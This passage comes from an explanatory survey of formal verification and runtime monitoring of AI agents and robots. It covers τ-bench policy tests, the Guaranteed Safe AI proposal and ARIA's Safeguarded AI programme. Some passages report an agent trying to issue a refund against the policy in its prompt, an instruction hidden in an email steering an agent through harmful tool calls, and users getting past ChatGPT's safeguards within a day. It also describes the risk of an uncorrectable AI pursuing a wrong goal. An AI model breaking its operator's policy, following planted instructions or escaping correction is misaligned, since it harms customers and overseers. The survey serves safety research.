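*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates part of the missing model from experience. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often the agent goes from one combination of facts to another. From these counts, a program calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. The counts reflect the agent's habits as well as the household, so they can be used to predict what will probably happen next, but not what would happen if the agent acted differently.

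They tested this with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in simulated households:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent if the probability is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent if it is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent if it is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe runs by 65.37% and completed tasks by about a fifth. The strictest setting was safer still, but in most runs with it the agent neither did harm nor finished the task. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs, far fewer than their formal accuracy guarantee requires, so the probabilities are rough.

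### Principles in ordinary language

Developers also tell agents what to do in ordinary language. Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model to follow a list of written principles. A principle such as "treat customers fairly" applies to refunds, insults and requests that nobody foresaw. The formal refund rule covers only the refund tool, so it does not apply if the agent issues store credit through a second tool. But Dantas and colleagues note that Constitutional AI's 58 principles have no formal semantics, so two of them may conflict, and nobody can prove or disprove that the model complies with any one of them.

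An agent may violate even a fairly precise policy if the policy exists only in its prompt. Kamath and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The shop's policy says that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. One customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply although the policy was in its prompt. Over the whole test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the policies 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both conformed 100% of the time.

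Kamath and colleagues compared several safeguards on open-weight models. Average conformance was 38% with no safeguard, 74% when a second language model judged each call against the English policy, 82% with AgentSpec rules and 100% with Agent-C. They wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the 82% may reflect those rules as much as the AgentSpec language.

The 100% figure also measures only conformance to the formulas, which may not match the English text. The published condition for refunds accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the shop depends on the refund tool to check both.

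### What the evidence supports

In 2026, Dantas and colleagues published a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what language-model agents may do. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, and cite the 65.37% reduction in the household study. (They give the completion rate there as 80.4%, but that is the share of the original rate that remained.)

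They rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine. Seven claims, including that enforcement can achieve 100% conformance, received the lowest rating, "very low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The other two received "moderate": that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models usually produce grammatically correct formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL).

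The review also has gaps. One reviewer did the original screening. When three of the authors repeated the search and screening, they found ten eligible studies that the first search should have found.

The finding that Dantas and colleagues consider most important also has a very low rating. It comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open-weight models on 165 τ-bench tasks in 2,970 runs. In some runs, a verifier checked each proposed action and could reject it up to three times, after which the system let the action through. For one model on the shop tasks, the verifier caught 94.1% of the proposed actions that broke the policy. Yet in most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks were completed correctly without any violation.

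| Model and setting | Correct, no verifier | Correct and safe, no verifier | Correct, with verifier | Correct and safe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The table doesn't support the review's claim that this is a drawback of enforcement. Almost no tasks ended safely without the verifier either, and for GLM-4-9B in the airline setting the verifier helped. The verifier failed to turn unsafe runs into safe ones because the agents reached unsafe results by other routes, and one violation that gets through makes a run unsafe. The verifier did increase computation, since the models processed two to three times as much text.

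The verifier was the same small language model, prompted to compare each action with the policy in English, rather than a formal rule. On the same benchmark, Kamath and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C completed 75.2% of tasks while complying with the policy. Most of the difference between the two studies' results must come from the model, since Claude reached 71.8% with no safeguard. The studies also count violations differently.

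### Rules for actions and specifications of tasks

An agent that refuses every refund never violates ¬refund W verify. It satisfies every other ban on calls as well, just as a robot that sits at its dock satisfies G ¬c. A specification of the task would also have to require the refund when the customer is entitled to one:

(¬refund W verify) ∧ G (entitled → F refund)

A program that refuses calls can enforce the first half. It can't enforce the second, because refusing calls never produces a refund.

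An agent can follow a procedure closely and still get the wrong answer, or break some of its rules and get the right one. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models multi-step procedures to carry out with simple arithmetic tools, and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. A high score doesn't show that the procedure itself was good. Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 0.87 but gave the right answer only 43% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.74 and was right 94% of the time.

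Rules about single calls can also miss harm that builds up over several calls. An instruction hidden in an email can lead an agent through a series of calls that each look ordinary. Rules that cover the whole trace can catch such a series, but they also raise false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test on recorded runs in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs.

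Refusing a tool call affects the rest of the task. If the agent has already cancelled an order when a rule blocks the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction can do harm. But a refusal can also help the agent complete the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on tool calls raised the success rate on one benchmark, because they prevented database changes that the agent could not have undone.

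τ-bench measures success by comparing the final database with a target prepared for each task. The target specifies the intended outcome, so researchers can identify an agent that follows every rule but still fails the customer. A shop has no such target for a new request, so it can use its rules to check whether the agent verified the customer's identity, but not whether the agent solved the customer's problem.

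## Connecting formal symbols to the real world

A shop's software records every tool call exactly, so nobody has to wonder whether the agent called the refund tool. The hospital robot has to work out from camera images and laser readings whether a person is in its way. Suppose it must stop whenever there is one:

G (person → X stopped)

The robot's program can't test "person". It can only test "detected", which is true when the camera software reports a person. An engineer can therefore prove only this about the program:

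G (detected → X stopped)

The first formula follows from the second if we assume G (person → detected), which means that the software reports a person whenever one is in the way. No proof about the stopping program can establish this assumption, because it is about the camera, the hospital and the people in it. Fisher and colleagues also left such assumptions unchecked, verifying only whether an agent's choices were right given its beliefs. Tying a symbol such as "person" to the thing it stands for is called grounding.

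### No formula for a pedestrian

To prove the assumption, an engineer would need a formal specification of the camera software. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) asks what the specification could be for software that a car uses to distinguish humans from other objects. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for testing such systems, calls writing this kind of specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

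To a computer, a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is a list of 921,600 numbers between 0 and 255. A specification for software that detects pedestrians would be a condition on these numbers that is true exactly when the image shows a person, who may be sitting, bending down or half hidden behind a trolley. Nobody knows such a condition. *CAMUS* (2019) adds that nobody can even describe which lists of numbers are meaningful images. A method that could always find the number and location of pedestrians in an image would already do what the software is meant to do. In practice, developers train the software on a large set of images that people have labelled, and this set is the closest thing to a specification.

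*CAMUS* proposes using a simulator to define terms such as "pedestrian". The simulator generates images from settings such as "one pedestrian, three metres ahead", and whatever it draws to represent the pedestrian counts as one. An engineer can then try to prove that the software avoids every simulated pedestrian. But the proof doesn't cover a patient lying on the floor under a blanket if the simulator can't draw one.

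### Specifying the whole robot

Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system, not the camera software separately. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This requirement doesn't mention images, and it allows harmless mistakes. Under the same requirement, a robot could stop for a coat stand or fail to notice a nurse at the far end of the hallway without violating it.

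*VERIFAI* tests systems against requirements like this in simulation, where the true distances are known. That helps engineers find dangerous mistakes before they release a robot. On the ward, however, the robot can measure its distance from people only with its sensors, so engineers must still assume that the sensors work.

### Bounding the error rate

Engineers can also measure how often the software fails and replace the assumption with a probability. Suppose the software misses 1% of the people the robot meets, never reporting them during the encounter. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing none of n people is 0.99ⁿ. The table assumes 50 encounters a day. Its last column adds a second sensor that also misses 1% of people, independently of the first, so both miss only one person in 10,000.

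| Period | People met | Chance of no misses, one sensor | Chance of no misses, two sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 0.605 | 0.995 |
| Week | 350 | 0.030 | 0.966 |
| Year | 18,250 | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰ | 0.161 |

"Always" has no time limit, and over an unlimited number of encounters the chance of no misses is zero for any fixed error rate above zero. A useful guarantee therefore has to state a period. For a 99% chance of a year without a miss, the robot may miss at most about one person in 1.8 million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 5.4 million encounters without a miss, which would take one robot about 300 years. (A miss isn't necessarily a collision, since most people step aside.)

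*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also multiplies the failure rates of redundant sensors, provided the failures are independent, but often they aren't. A patient lying on the floor may be below both the camera's view and the laser's beam, and if both sensors miss the same 1% of people, the second adds nothing. The miss rate can also depend on who is in the building. If the software misses every wheelchair user and nobody else, a robot on a ward without wheelchairs may go for years without a miss, while a robot on another ward may miss the same patient every morning.

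A measured rate may also become inaccurate when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Seshia and colleagues also suggest that designers look for assumptions that the system can check while it runs and that, if they hold, guarantee it meets the specification. The hospital robot could check that the lights are on, that nothing covers the camera, and that the laser detects no object where the camera software reports an empty floor. If a check fails, the robot stops.

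These checks can only confirm that the robot is working in conditions like those in which the software did well in tests. They can't confirm G (person → detected), because that would take a second detector that is never wrong. Seshia and colleagues had extracted assumptions about such conditions only in simple cases.

### Side effects that nobody listed

A robot with perfect sensors can still do damage that its specification doesn't prohibit. Suppose an oxygen hose is lying across the hallway. The specification F m ∧ G ¬c requires only that the robot deliver the medicine and stay out of the surgical corridor, so it allows the robot to drive over the hose. If the dynamics model doesn't include hoses, the planner can't predict the damage.

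The specifier can forbid driving over hoses, but then has to think of fire doors, wet floors and sleeping patients too. Adding "and change nothing else" would be easier, but taken literally it requires every proposition except m to keep its initial value, which the robot violates as soon as it moves or uses its battery. The specifier can make exceptions for movement and battery use, but the requirement is still violated if someone else changes something, such as a nurse opening a window. A robot that could predict this would have a reason to keep the nurse away from the window.

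A better comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". The window no longer counts, because the nurse would have opened it anyway. But the model now has to predict events that never happen. It also isn't always clear what doing nothing means. A car whose controller does nothing at 100 km/h will probably crash, so almost anything the controller does looks harmless by comparison.

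The effects that people want have further effects. A patient who gets the medicine may go home sooner, which frees the bed for someone else. Neither would have happened if the robot had stayed at its dock, so a rule against all differences from that case would count both as side effects. Ammann's example avoids this by limiting only harmful outcomes, but then someone has to define harm.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

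Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes Seshia and Wing, want developers of powerful AI to give quantitative guarantees that their systems are safe. They argue that testing alone can't provide these. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposal, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

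- A world model predicts what would happen in the world as a result of the AI's output.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. It may give a proof, a limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with enough computation.

The hospital robot already has a small version of this, with a floor plan, the formula G ¬c and a model checker. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to systems with much wider effects, such as AI that does medical research.

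A world model for such systems usually has to include people, whom nobody can predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model contain a set of possible actions for each person, and that the verifier check all of them. For example, the model could allow every visitor to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. This is true of nearly all visitors and doesn't require predicting any of them. But if the robot needs a second to stop, it has to start braking when a visitor is still two metres plus its own stopping distance away, so it might never move in a crowded hallway. Seshia and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in city traffic, where models that allow too much are likely to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

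Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from none to one that encodes everything humans might want in every context. G ¬c falls between these extremes because it is a handwritten rule about one limited property. At the next level, the specification is still a logical formula, but neural networks are used to determine whether some of its propositions are true. The camera software then becomes part of the specification. If it doesn't recognize wheelchair users as people, a robot proved to stop for every "person" can still run into them.

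A specification that an AI must never harm anyone needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Suppose a robot delivers prescribed medicine and the patient has an allergic reaction. Whether the robot harmed the patient depends on whether the delivery or the prescription counts as the cause. It also depends on what we compare the result with, since the patient might have been even worse off without the medicine.

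Dalrymple and colleagues note that theoretical definitions of harm exist but are hard to apply. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. The paper therefore suggests replacing harm with narrower criteria where possible, such as a limit on how dangerous a newly identified molecule is allowed to be, and using several specifications at once.

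### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars would not fail because of its own bugs, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

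*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that the temperature will stay below 50 can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. The model therefore doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, which Dickson had considered unobtainable. If events depart from the model's predictions, a monitor can switch to a more cautious backup controller.

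A model can set bounds on temperatures and walking speeds because they have known limits. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could set such bounds for human psychology. If the model allows that any message could persuade a reader of anything, the verifier has to reject every message. A narrower model would have to be right about what people can be persuaded of.

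Dickson also claims that most supporters of the approach hope to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme, replies that the approach doesn't depend on this, and the 2024 paper does allow limits on the probability of failure. However, the reliability of such a limit depends on the accuracy of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. They suggest running a system only for a limited period and then verifying it again.

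Another dispute is about machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that one of the proposals Dickson criticizes was only for a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list of pathogens doesn't require a model of the body, but it would miss a harmful virus that isn't on the list.

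Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps only if people can review the model, which may be very large.

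They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Richens and colleagues' theorem about capable agents gives this some support. But a model that exists only inside an AI is of little use to a verifier until someone can extract and check it.

Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann lists this among the problems that still need work.

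### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, started under Dalrymple and ends in 2027. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which were to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine more teams joined to work on applications.

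ARIA then cancelled an £18 million plan to develop its own machine-learning methods. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a second round of applications that would have controlled physical systems, but let existing projects finish.

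Ammann also writes in the May 2026 plan that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and on open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models and write proofs. ARIA is providing £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The team is now working with companies on AI tools, but ARIA doesn't describe any AI system already in use that has the kind of guarantee it originally set out to demonstrate.

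ARIA changed direction because AI was advancing quickly and cybersecurity was urgent. The new focus also makes grounding easier. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that decides which network traffic to let through. Network traffic already consists of bits, so it is easier to specify formally than a claim such as "this image shows a pedestrian". "This message comes from an approved address" has an exact formula, although the formula doesn't show who is using the address.

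### Defining a complete goal

Guaranteed Safe AI limits a system whose goal comes from elsewhere. Formal-goal alignment is an attempt to define the goal itself, entirely in mathematics, so that the results would be good even if an extremely powerful AI pursued it. Its supporters don't want the goal to depend on concepts the AI has learned, such as "patient" or "harm", because those concepts may change as the AI keeps learning.

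The main difficulty is connecting such a goal to the real world. One candidate, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), defines the goal by what a particular person would write if given a question and time to think. The question is stored as a long, unique string of data on a computer. The formula has to find that string in a mathematical description of the universe, then determine what the person would have written if the string had contained a different question. No computer could calculate this exactly, so the AI would have to estimate the answer. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI that would reliably pursue a goal defined this way. If the formula picked out the wrong string, the AI would pursue the wrong goal and might be too powerful for anyone to correct.
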